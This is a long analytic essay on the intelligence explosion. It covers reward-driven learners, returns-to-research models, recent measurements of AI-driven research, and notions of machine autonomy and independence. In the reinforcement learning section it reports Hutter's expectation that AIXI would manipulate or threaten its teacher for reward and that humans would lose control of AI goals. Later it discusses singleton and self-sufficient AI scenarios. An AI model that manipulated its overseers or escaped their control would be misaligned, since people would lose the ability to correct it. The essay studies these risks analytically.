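AIXI belongs to the theory of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it more reward. The cognitive roboticist Murray Shanahan (2015), in *The Technological Singularity*, also took reinforcement learning as a foundation, according to the review *The Technological Singularity, Murray Shanahan* (2024). A reinforcement learner that plans ahead has three parts: a reward function that scores what happens, a learned model of the world that predicts the results of actions, and an optimiser that looks for the actions with the highest expected reward.

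A greenhouse controller could work this way. Its reward function might be the value of the tomatoes minus the cost of heating. Its model would learn how warmth and watering affect the crop, and its optimiser would try thousands of schedules in the model before choosing one. If the harvest was smaller than predicted, the controller would correct its model and plan again.

This structure is close to the five-part definition. The model represents the world, the optimiser supplies the computation, and the harvest provides the feedback. The reward function has no counterpart among the three components. A definition that lists parts needs to include a reward function or some other source of goals, because a system with a perfect model and unlimited computing power would still have no basis for choosing one schedule over another.

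Feedback also doesn't correct the reward function the way it corrects the model. Suppose the designers forgot to include a penalty for using water. The controller might drain the local well and still predict the harvest as accurately as before, so its calculations would show no error. Only someone outside the loop who cared about the well would see a mistake. The controller has operational autonomy, but its goals come from its designers.

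More intelligence wouldn't necessarily make such a system easier to direct. Hutter thought AIXI would probably listen to a teacher but also probably manipulate or threaten the teacher to get more reward. He expected that humans would eventually lose control of the goals of self-reproducing AI, and that competition would favour systems that try to acquire computing resources. That would be a form of goal autonomy nobody had designed. His prediction assumes many competing systems, and he allowed that a single system or a tightly regulated society might turn out quite differently.

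### A brain in a vat

In *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen argued that a reasoning system could not become superintelligent by itself, because intelligence depends on a rich, continuous exchange with the world through senses and movement. A closed system, like the brain kept alive in a vat in philosophers' thought experiments, has no such exchange. He thought superhuman intelligence could emerge only from a network of people, computers and other technologies, which he called the Global Brain.

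In 2012 Heylighen objected to the idea of an explosion inside a single machine, not to rapid change. In earlier work that Sandberg describes, he had drawn on a model much like Kremer's, in which population and technology drive each other towards a finite-time singularity, and he had expected a global superorganism to form fairly soon.

Chalmers replied that his argument does not require an isolated machine. If intelligence needs a body and a culture, designers can give an AI a robot body and surround it with other intelligent systems. The same answer applies to a system spread across a network, because its sensors and motors serve as a body and the people and programs it deals with are part of its environment. Chalmers added that designers could also simulate a brain's surroundings along with the brain, though this would take more computing power.

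One part of this reply is weaker than the other, because a simulated environment contains only what its makers put into it and what follows from that. Hutter lists the discovery of new physics among the things that may be impossible in a virtual world. Experiments in a simulated chip factory could produce a better layout for transistors whose behaviour the factory's makers already understood, but they couldn't reveal that the makers had misunderstood a material.

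A robot in a real laboratory could make that discovery, so embodiment answers Heylighen's objection in principle. But embodiment also limits the machine to the speed of real experiments and makes it depend on whoever maintains the laboratory. The Global Brain has plenty of contact with the world, but it can't be independent of people because they are part of it.

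## 2013 to 2026: whether the feedback is strong enough to run away

Chalmers thought the case for an intelligence explosion might depend largely on whether more intelligent machines are proportionately better at designing their successors. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky treated this as a question about investment. An AI system can put its thinking into improving AI, and he asked whether the gain, which he called the return on cognitive reinvestment, is large enough for growth to sustain itself. Researchers have since turned his question into a number they can try to estimate.

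### The returns parameter

The question usually concerns software alone. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which AI systems enlarge the workforce that does AI research, and the larger workforce builds better AI systems. Researchers at Forethought measure the strength of this loop with a returns parameter, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

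Software efficiency is the performance an AI system gets from a given amount of computation. Cumulative research input is all the research done on AI software up to a given date. If r = 1.4, doubling cumulative research input makes software 2^1.4, or about 2.6, times as efficient.

To double efficiency, the research total has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. Now suppose that software does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient does twice as much research in a month, so each doubling takes

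2^(1/r) / 2

times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes a year, this gives:

| | r = 1.4 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work for each doubling, compared with the last | 1.64 times | 2 times | 2.69 times |
| Time for each doubling, compared with the last | 0.82 times | the same | 1.35 times |
| Time until software is about 1,000 times as efficient | 4.8 years | 10 years | 53 years |
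| Time for infinitely many doublings | 5.6 years | no limit | no limit |

At r = 1.4, there is a finite-time singularity. At r = 0.7, the machines keep improving, but the tenth doubling alone takes more than 14 years. The value r = 1 separates the two cases, just as an exponent of 1 does in the equations of Moravec and Kurzweil. These results assume that r stays constant, which nobody has a good reason to expect over a thousandfold improvement.

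### Thorstad's case against runaway growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but gives five reasons to doubt the growth that singularity theorists expect to follow.

One of Thorstad's arguments is that the hypothesis needs extraordinary evidence because it makes an extraordinary prediction, that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate through several orders of magnitude. As a warning, he cites world population, which demographers now expect to level off at around 11 billion despite its earlier acceleration. The prediction is less surprising when compared with the long acceleration in Kremer's population data, but that history is weak evidence about machine intelligence in particular.

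Thorstad also compares research to fishing in a pond where nobody puts the fish back. The easy ones go first, and the rest take longer to catch. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. His main example from computing is Moore's law, which chipmakers sustained from 1971 to 2014 by spending much more on research as it became 18 times less productive. He thinks machines would face the same problem, since it comes from the subject rather than the researchers.

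This argument is weaker than it seems, because growth can run away even as the work gets harder. At r = 1.4, each doubling takes 64 per cent more work than the last, but the workforce doubles in the meantime. Thorstad would have to show that the work gets harder faster than the workforce grows. Moore's law is an awkward example for him. If chip capacity doubled every two years while research effort rose 18-fold, capacity doubled about 21 times for four doublings of effort, which gives an r of about 5. Chip progress stayed exponential rather than running away because people did the extra research, and their number doesn't double whenever chip capacity does. The value of r for AI software can't be inferred from any of this.

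His argument from bottlenecks is stronger. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a program without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole program becomes at most ten times as fast. The same arithmetic applies to a research project, where the remaining tenth might be running an experiment or waiting for chips. A high r doesn't refute this argument, because researchers estimate r from periods when labour, chips and money all grew together, and its value could fall once one of them stopped growing.

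Thorstad adds that physical limits tend to end rapid growth. Transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, circuits overheat when too much energy passes through them, and a new chip plant costs billions of dollars. These constraints mostly affect hardware, so a feedback loop confined to software could run for a while on existing chips, although software efficiency must have a ceiling too.

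Finally, Thorstad doubts that intelligence grows in proportion to computing power. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would call computers 33 million times as intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration in which exponential increases in computing brought only linear gains in performance. Whether gains look linear depends on the scale, however. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and each 400-point increase multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Thorstad is still right that anyone who predicts an explosion in intelligence should specify the scale used to measure it.

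Thorstad also questions Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis, a comparison of Turing with an average person. This is a single case from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries remained to be made. Thorstad also suggests that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems. If so, Turing's success is poor evidence that design ability rises with intelligence.

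Bostrom's version of the argument, from 2014, is a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is design effort weighted by its quality, and recalcitrance is the effort that each further unit of intelligence requires. Bostrom expected recalcitrance to stay low in several scenarios. In one, engineers who had emulated one brain could quickly simplify the emulation or copy other people's brains. Thorstad finds this plausible but thinks it supports only an early burst of improvement. Bostrom also allowed that returns might soon diminish.

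### Estimates of r and the value of a copy

*Rebooting the singularity*, by Tom Davidson of Forethought and a co-author who posts as cdkg, answers recent philosophical critics of the singularity hypothesis. They distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety and is supported by much better arguments. That may be true, but it doesn't defend the strong version, which is Thorstad's main target, so they also offer a mathematical model and evidence that strong growth is plausible.

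Some of that evidence comes from a 2024 survey of software research by Ege Erdil and colleagues. The draft gave r = 1.51 for linear programming, a method of finding the best plan under a set of constraints, but a reader who checked the survey found 1.077. Both values are above 1, but at 1.51 all the doublings together take about five times as long as the first, and at 1.077 they take about 21 times as long. The reader also noticed that the lower bound of a 90 per cent interval should be 0.82 instead of 0.082, and cdkg agreed. The corrected interval, from 0.82 to 2.42, still includes values below 1, where the feedback fizzles, and values above 1, where it runs away.

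Another Forethought report, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulates what happens after AI systems take over AI research. The outcome depends on three quantities:

- how much faster software progress becomes at first, which the report puts between 2 and 32 times
- whether progress then accelerates, which has a 60 per cent chance
- how far software can improve before it reaches its limits, which is 6 to 16 factors of ten.

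The simulation repeatedly draws random values from these ranges. In about 60 per cent of runs, at least three years of progress at the earlier pace takes place in one year or less, and in about 20 per cent, at least ten years of progress does. Forethought assumed that computing for experiments stays constant and that research labour is proportional to the level of the software. The modellers chose the ranges, so the percentages are based more on judgement than on measurement.

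A commenter on *Rebooting the singularity* also objected to the assumption about labour, arguing that two copies of an AI system are not like two new researchers because the copies have the same ideas and training. cdkg replied that copies of a talented researcher called Ava could retrain and come up with new ideas, whereas a company that hired the same number of engineers would gradually run out of candidates as good as her. The commenter accepted that a few Avas would increase output roughly in proportion, but thought a company staffed entirely by them would be "a literal groupthink factory".

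*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes a sharper version of this objection. It argues that quantity can't always replace quality, since it is implausible that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. The paper divides AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can perform, and efficiency, the research output per unit of computation on those tasks. Greater efficiency lets more copies of a system run on the same amount of computation, but extra copies can't do tasks that no single copy can do.

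### Experiments and chips

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill attribute much of the disagreement among experts to flawed data and models behind existing estimates. The role of computing power is a large part of the problem.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and final training runs the other 10 per cent. A fixed stock of chips might slow a software explosion only a little if researchers can make up for scarce experiments by thinking harder about each one. But if every idea needs its own large experiment, adding researchers just leaves more ideas waiting for computing time.

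Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to answer this using changes in the relative prices of labour and computing, but their results were inconclusive. The cleanest test would be for a company to give its teams random amounts of labour and computing. Since that is expensive, Cunningham and colleagues also suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

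Better algorithms may also need more chips to be useful. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated that progress in the main stage of training cuts the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 2.5 a year in the largest models, but only 1.5 in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with

C = min(A, T) × T,

where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training computation. With T = 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it to 1,000 adds nothing more. In that world, an automated laboratory without new chips would soon be inventing algorithms that it couldn't use. There is a less discouraging explanation, however. Researchers may have concentrated on algorithms for large models because they expected to have more computing, and they might find better ones for small models if they had to.

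### Measurements from outside and inside the companies

Cunningham and Whitfill work at METR, an organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI. They wrote about recursive self-improvement because they want to know whether to expect progress in AI capabilities to speed up (METR, 2026). METR's main evidence on this is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes in 50% of attempts. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, so a system with a one-hour horizon can itself run for much more or less than an hour.

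METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). The horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole series from 2019. A correction in March reduced recent values by up to 20 per cent. In May, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its tasks can't give reliable values above 16 hours. The measure is therefore unreliable for the most capable systems, the ones most likely to show an acceleration.

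Positive feedback would shorten the doubling time, but so would bigger budgets. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the computation used to train AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that the staff of leading companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. Isolating the effect of feedback would require knowing how fast AI would have improved without this growth. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score, also looks steadier than the time horizon. In Epoch AI's data for September 2026, the best score rose by about 14 points a year over the previous two years.

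Companies can see more of the feedback loop, but their figures are self-reported. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from copying short snippets out of chatbots to using agents that write whole files. It also reports that engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, since a program can get longer without getting better. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart that shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly 600 dollars in late August. Spending measures what goes into research, and the results may have grown much less.

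In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. The company also reported that September that it had found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress.

These two findings are compatible. In Moravec's mixed case, where people and machines both produce knowledge, a machine share of 26 per cent makes total knowledge grow only 1.35 times as fast as it would with people alone. Doubling the rate would take a share of 50 per cent. Leading a piece of work also differs from supplying the knowledge it produces. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly warns that a growing role for AI in research does not by itself demonstrate a sustained process of improvement.

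The technology writer Ramez Naam was sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), citing OpenAI's tests on real research tasks, where he found the results flat. His reading is a useful check on the spending and code figures because the feedback loop depends more directly on finished research tasks. But flat results up to September don't rule out a stronger loop later.

### A threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

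Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate how close the feedback loop is to running away. They define self-sustaining acceleration as progress in AI capabilities that speeds up without growth in outside inputs, such as human labour and training computation. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for a finite-time singularity in capabilities.

In their model, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, more capable systems add to research effort, and research effort produces better algorithms. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. For example, if a 1 per cent rise in capability adds 0.1 per cent to research effort, that elasticity is 0.1. The loop accelerates by itself if

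(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to algorithms) > 1.

The return to research is essentially r. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. They take both to grow threefold a year, which gives 1. They measure capability as an exponential of the ECI score, so one extra point is roughly one unit of growth in capability. If better algorithms help in the same way as more computing, Epoch's data put the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency at about 6.5. Doubling either algorithmic efficiency or computing would then add about 4.5 points to the ECI score.

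The remaining factor is the response of research effort, for which there is almost no direct evidence. The product exceeds 1 only if this response is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point would have to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 differ by one point, so Anthropic would meet the condition if replacing 4.7 with 4.8 raised its research productivity by that much.

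To test this, Cunningham and colleagues started from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. At the time there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic staff have since reported being about four times as productive with Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9 per cent a point, since 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is roughly 4. The whole product is then about 0.56, which is below the threshold. Productivity would have had to rise nearly twelvefold over the same 16 points to reach it.

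Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger. They also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It comes from a survey in which staff judged their own productivity, and engineering is only part of research. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 per cent a point over 16 points. The calculation is also imprecise because it combines the fourfold figure, from the report on Claude Mythos Preview, with the 16 points for Opus 4.8.

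Other uncertainties could reverse this conclusion. The 9 per cent is an average, and if the whole fourfold gain had come with the last nine points, the loop would already be at the threshold for running away. The result is just as sensitive to r. The threefold figure for algorithmic progress covers only the main stage of training. For the whole process of building a model, one estimate is 3.5-fold a year and another is tenfold. With the rest of the calculation unchanged, the first gives a product of 0.64, which is below the threshold, and the second gives 1.18, which is above it.

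Cunningham and colleagues also leave feedback through revenue out of the calculation because it works more slowly. More capable AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips and data, which improve AI further. This loop would add to the total feedback, though limits on data could weaken it.

A feedback loop that passes the threshold may later fall back below it. Suppose an AI system's computation is split equally between two necessary processes, and machines can improve only one of them. Making that process a thousand times as efficient would still leave the whole system less than twice as efficient as before. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, which ends unless machines become able to improve the other process too.

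The acceleration could also stay within a few fields. Machines might become very good at improving algorithms, where a computer can quickly check each attempt, but progress more slowly at work that is harder to check. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. Machines could solve long-standing problems in mathematics while messier fields progressed slowly. That would fit Good's argument in machine design, but most other technology could keep developing at its old pace.

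## 2018 to 2026: autonomy and independence as the test of a singularity

The returns parameter and the time horizon describe how fast machines improve. They would have the same values whether engineers approved every step or could no longer stop the process. The five-part definition also requires the system to act autonomously and to be independent of people. "Autonomous" and "independent" each have several meanings, and a machine can meet one meaning without meeting the others.

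### Kinds of autonomy

In AI and robotics, autonomy usually means the ability to operate without human guidance, as the philosopher Totschnig (2019) notes in *Fully autonomous AI*. His example is the assembly line, where robots do delicate work reliably because engineers have carefully prepared their surroundings. This kind of autonomy, called operational autonomy, can be very shallow. If someone moved the conveyor belt ten centimetres, the robots might keep welding where the parts used to be.

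A machine has more autonomy if it learns things that its designers did not build in. Gomila and Müller (2012), in *Challenges for Artificial Cognitive Systems*, count it as progress when programmers stop trying to cover every possibility and a system modifies itself in response to its own experience. A cleaning robot that follows a timetable has only operational autonomy. If it learns that the hall gets dirty on wet days and starts cleaning it then, it has more autonomy, although it still cleans because people want clean floors.

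Philosophers usually reserve the word "autonomy" for goal autonomy, an agent's ability to decide for itself what its goal or principle of action will be. In *Autonomy*, Wheeler describes the fear that a superintelligence with this ability would generate goals radically different from humankind's. Most writers on the long-term risks of AI doubt that a machine could rationally change its final goal, because it would judge the change by the goal it already had and find it a mistake. In *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), Totschnig replies that this view depends on questionable assumptions about goals and values. He thinks a general AI may well modify its final goal as its understanding of the world develops.

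Suppose a machine has the goal of preventing forest fires and learns that small fires keep a forest healthy. If it starts lighting small fires, it may have changed its final goal, or it may have realised that preventing fires was always a means to a healthy forest. Its behaviour fits both explanations. According to a commentary also titled *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig holds that a system's values would control such changes in its goals. That explains why a machine might make them, but a defender of the usual view can answer that those values are the real final goal and that the machine did not choose them.

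*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) distinguishes three levels of autonomy. At the highest, a machine can develop its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight. Either property can occur without the other, because people could supervise a machine that sets its own goals or fail to supervise one that doesn't. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* argues from duty-based ethics that moral constraints are part of autonomy, so a truly autonomous machine must be ethical. By that definition, the machine Wheeler describes would not be autonomous, but it would be just as dangerous.

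The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela instead called a system autopoietic, or self-producing, if its processes make the components that keep those processes going and separate the system from its surroundings. In a living cell, for example, proteins help build the membrane, and the membrane holds the proteins together. Briscoe and Dini (2010), in *Towards Autopoietic Computing*, explain that such a system is closed in its organisation but open to energy and matter, so the cell still has to take in food. A bacterium maintains itself without choosing any ends. Assembly-line robots are not autopoietic, because they make cars rather than their own components.

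### The world model and feedback in Sifakis's architecture

The computer scientist Joseph Sifakis (2018), in *Autonomous Systems*, defines autonomy as an agent's capacity to achieve a set of coordinated goals by its own means, without human intervention, while adapting to changes in its environment. He divides this capacity into five functions. In a self-driving car they would work roughly as follows:

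1. Perception turns camera and sensor signals into objects, such as a cyclist with a position and a speed.
2. Reflection uses these objects to build and update a model of the car's surroundings.
3. Goal management decides which goals to pursue and gives critical ones, such as avoiding a collision, priority over those that only save time or fuel.
4. Planning works out from the model how to achieve the chosen goals.
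5. Self-adaptation monitors the other four, learns from experience and adjusts the goals and plans when conditions change.

The world model is part of reflection, and planning does most of the computation over it. Sifakis treats the agent's surroundings as a set of states and divides the changes between those states into those the agent controls and those it doesn't. A good plan reaches the target state and avoids the bad ones whatever uncontrolled changes occur. For example, a car at a junction should pull out only if nothing the other driver can do would then cause a crash.

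The car has two feedback loops. In the outer loop, the car acts, perception registers what happened and reflection updates the model. In the inner loop, self-adaptation checks and corrects the other functions, perhaps by learning that the brakes take longer to stop the car on a wet road. These loops keep the car on course without designing a better one, so Sifakis's architecture has all three components of the five-part definition but no recursive self-improvement.

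The designers also limit what the agent can add to its model. They list the relevant kinds of agent and object, and reflection can add a change in the surroundings only if it matches a pattern already in the system's store of knowledge. They also supply the list of goals, though self-adaptation can add or remove goals in response to an exceptional event or a request from another agent. This is a step towards goal autonomy in Totschnig's sense but falls short of it.

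Sifakis does not count a thermostat as autonomous because it switches between two modes under a fixed rule, its goals never change, and its signals need no interpretation. For other machines, he treats autonomy as a division of the five functions between people and machines, and a system is fully autonomous if machines carry out all five. The car industry's scale runs from level 0, with no automation, to level 5, where no human intervention is necessary. A level 5 robotic taxi can be fully autonomous on this scale without choosing its own ends or being independent of people, since it still goes where its passenger asks and somebody has to replace its tyres.

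### AI that could survive without people

Independence concerns what a machine needs from people, regardless of who makes its decisions. Kraikivski cites viruses and worms as evidence that programs can already copy and spread themselves. A worm does this without its author's help, but it still depends on people to build, power and repair the computers it runs on.

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about forecasting AI, proposed a test of material independence in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026). She wanted a clearer milestone than artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term people interpret in very different ways. Under her test, a population of AI systems, together with its chips, robots and power supply, is self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died.

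To avoid powering down, the AI population would first need robots to maintain the power stations, the grid and the buildings that house the chips. It could grow for a while by making its software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same hardware. When those gains ran out, it would have to mine high-purity quartz, make silicon wafers, etch chips and build new data centres and power sources. It might also have to find substitutes for scarce materials, deal with its own pollution and protect itself against geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks this would eventually require new science far beyond what humans know.

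AI systems could have the necessary abilities and still fail the test. If they could run a power station through robots, but people had kept the job and nobody had built the robots, the systems might not survive long enough to build them. Cotra doesn't regard this as a flaw in the test, because she expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate quickly once they can. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years.

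In January 2026 Cotra thought that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who debated her in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, called that timeline "pretty unlikely" but found it hard to give a number. They disagreed largely about whether factories, mines and power grids can change as fast as software. Cotra's forecast covers the whole supply chain, so rapid progress on coding tasks supports only part of it.

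Self-sufficiency does not imply an intelligence explosion. Ajeya Cotra expects that a self-sufficient population would quickly train much more capable systems, but she leaves this out of the definition to keep the threshold low. In another post, she describes a stage well past bare self-sufficiency, at which humans would hinder the pursuit of any physical goal whose success an outsider could judge. A population that could barely keep its power stations running would pass the January test long before it reached that stage.

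### A formal metric and successive generations

Several authors have built autonomy or independence into their definitions of the singularity. *The Advent of Technological Singularity* requires that someone create a general artificial intelligence, that it be possible to replicate it, and that it become visible. The paper treats replication as settled because von Neumann showed how a machine can copy itself, and visibility as certain because nobody could keep such a machine secret. But von Neumann's automaton drew on a reservoir of ready-made parts, so it did not settle whether a machine could copy itself without suppliers. The visibility condition also makes the singularity depend on who knows about the machine, which is unrelated to the machine's autonomy.

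The paper calculates a probability for the remaining condition. It lists nine abilities that general intelligence requires and starts each at a probability of 50 per cent. It then uses seven AI successes to raise these probabilities with Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability from evidence. For example, the Go programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero each triple the odds for reasoning, which raises its probability from 50 to 75 and then to 90 per cent. The average over the nine abilities is 83 per cent, which the paper presents as the probability that general AI will arrive. It adds that the calculation does not give a date for this.

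If general intelligence requires all nine abilities at once, the average is the wrong figure. The probability of achieving all nine can't be higher than that of the least likely ability, which is 50 per cent, and would be about 14 per cent if the abilities were statistically independent.

The calculation is also weakest on autonomy. The paper has no evidence about proactivity (the initiative to find interesting problems) and leaves it at 50 per cent. It puts the search for purposes at 99 per cent, based entirely on programs that played chess, Go and poker, but people chose each game and told the program what counted as winning.

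In *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space*, Rosenbloom instead tests for a singularity by counting successive generations of ever better machines. He defines autonomy as the ability to choose one's own goals and pursue them without outside interference, but does not require it for a singularity. Under his test, a machine ten generations removed from human designers could still rely on a customer for its goals and the grid for its electricity.

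His definition doesn't require feedback within each machine's lifetime either. He recognises three levels of intelligence, and a machine can be superhuman at any of them. At the lowest level, a machine chooses the best action given its present sensations, memories and goals, without the lifelong learning that defines the second level. A series of machines that improved only from one generation to the next could therefore meet his conditions.

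### Takahashi's branch points

The computational biologist Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, gives autonomy a larger role. The paper, which first appeared in Japanese in 2018, describes four possible outcomes:

- In the upper-bound scenario, machines never become able to operate autonomously without human instructions.
- In the ecosystem scenario, many autonomous systems depend on one another and on human society.
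- In the multipolar scenario, one system could become dominant, but treaties or other outside factors prevent it.
- In the singleton scenario, a single system gains an effective countermeasure to every move that its opponents could make.

The first branch point is whether machines can perceive, judge and act without instructions. Takahashi measures autonomy by how long a machine can do this, and expects companies to keep extending that time as long as the cost is reasonable. A machine that needs instructions once a month is more useful than one that needs them every hour. Autonomy would then spread through ordinary commercial decisions, whether or not machines wished to be free.

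Other constraints then limit how far the process goes. A machine has to be able to improve its own structure, which is much easier if engineers or the machine can work on one module at a time. It is also limited by the energy that computation uses. The physical minimum for erasing one bit at room temperature is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and a switch in a modern computer uses about 3,500 times as much. New hardware requires physical experiments, which can't run faster than the physical processes they involve.

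Takahashi's last two constraints limit what a single machine can gain over its rivals. Many prediction problems get exponentially harder as they grow, so extra computing power may bring only a logarithmic benefit. If every additional day of a forecast takes ten times as much computation, a machine with a thousand times its rival's computing power can forecast only three days further ahead. Distance also slows a large machine down. If its parts are 6,000 kilometres apart, light takes 20 milliseconds to travel between them, so the machine can't respond as a whole any faster. Local copies could respond faster but would need time to synchronise.

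Takahashi associates the technological singularity with a machine that renews its own physical infrastructure. This is part of what independence requires, since such a machine could not simply rely on a supplier for its next chip. Most of Vinge's other routes would stay within the ecosystem scenario. A person with an implanted computer starts at the human level and would also have to renew the system's physical elements to go further.

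The ecosystem scenario fits the five-part definition poorly, because people could lose the ability to direct and predict the machines while the machines still depended on people. Nobody could shut the machines down, because too much of human life would depend on them, as it already does on power grids and the internet. If the machines' interactions were complex enough, nobody could predict their overall behaviour either.

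### Two models that separate independence from runaway growth

Two small models show that independence and a finite-time singularity can each occur without the other. Let W be knowledge about building computers, as in Moravec's equations. In the first model, people add knowledge at a constant rate of 1, and machines add it in proportion to what is already known:

dW/dt = 1 + W.

If W starts at zero, the solution is W = exp(t) − 1. The machines' share of new knowledge is

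W/(1 + W) = 1 − exp(−t),

which tends to 100 per cent. Suppose that the machines on their own would double W every two years. They then produce half of the new knowledge after two years, 90 per cent after 6.6 years and 99 per cent after 13.3 years. Suppose also that they have learned to run their own mines and power stations by then. If everyone left at that point, progress would slow by 1 per cent, and W would go on doubling every two years. The machines are independent, but their growth is only exponential, so W never reaches infinity.

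In the second model, a fixed human input h multiplies everything that the machines do:

dW/dt = hW².

Starting from W = 1, the solution is

W = 1/(1 − ht),

which goes to infinity at t = 1/h. With h = 0.1 a year, this happens after ten years. But the machines can do nothing without people. If everyone stopped work after nine years, W would be 10 and would stay at 10. If they waited until a little over five weeks before the end, it would stay at 100.

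| | dW/dt = 1 + W | dW/dt = hW² |
|---|---|---|
| Growth while people take part | exponential | infinite at t = 1/h |
| Growth after people stop | continues | ends at once |
| Machines' share of new knowledge | tends to 100% | impossible to separate from the human share |

Moravec's mixed equation, dW/dt = 1 + exp(W), has both independence and a singularity in the strong sense, because W would still go to infinity if people left. The equation dW/dt = hW has neither. Independence is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for such a singularity.

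The second model is logically possible but a poor forecast, because it requires the same amount of human work to become more productive without limit. At W = 100, an hour of that work adds 10,000 times as much knowledge as at the start. If people needed at least a month to approve each doubling, the equation would stop holding two months before the singularity, when W was 60, and growth would settle at one doubling a month. The explosion in Solomonoff's 1985 equations also needed people to keep supplying something, in that case a budget.

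The first model also has a weakness, because its equation leaves out who maintains the machines and material independence has to be assumed separately. Machines could produce 99 per cent of new knowledge and still stop within days if people no longer maintained the power supply, so the machines' share of research is a poor measure of their independence.

### Degrees of autonomy and new dependencies

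Gomila and Müller say that autonomy comes in degrees. If so, and if a singularity requires autonomy, it is hard to see how the singularity could have a date. With Sifakis's five functions, it may even be impossible to rank two machines by autonomy. If one car handles perception and planning by itself and another handles perception and self-adaptation, neither is simply more autonomous.

Cotra's test avoids part of this problem, because a population of AI systems either could or could not keep copying itself without people. But nobody can run the test, and she expects a period in which it won't be clear how replaceable the last few human workers are. In the debate that Asterisk published, she suggested weaker milestones, such as how many people it would take to sustain a population of AI systems and how much expertise those people would need. If a million systems needed 50,000 people one year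 and 5,000 the next, observers could see that the systems were getting closer to independence, even if they couldn't tell exactly when the systems reached it.

The French sociologist Edgar Morin cast doubt on the idea of independence itself in his 2005 lecture *Restricted Complexity, General Complexity*. He argued that a living thing has to draw energy, matter and information from its environment to be autonomous, and that its dependencies multiply as its autonomy grows. His computer, for example, gave him more freedom to think for himself but made him depend on electricity and networks.

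Cotra's list of quartz, wafers, lithography machines and power stations supports Morin, because a self-sufficient AI population would need far more things than a bacterium does. Morin's argument rules out independence from everything, but the five-part definition requires only independence from people, who can go on strike or withdraw a permit. A population that had replaced every human supplier with a machine would depend on more things than before, but not on people. Morin's argument does show how difficult this would be, because each new capability may add a supplier that the population has to replace.

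### Organisms and algorithms

A more radical objection is that algorithms do not produce themselves, so they can't be autonomous in the way organisms are. Briscoe and Dini report an argument by the biologist Juan-Carlos Letelier and colleagues that no Turing machine, and so no ordinary computer, can simulate an autopoietic (self-producing) system. They reason that the circular processes in such a system keep creating new states, with no upper limit that anyone can set, and conclude that the usual theory of computation does not apply to it.

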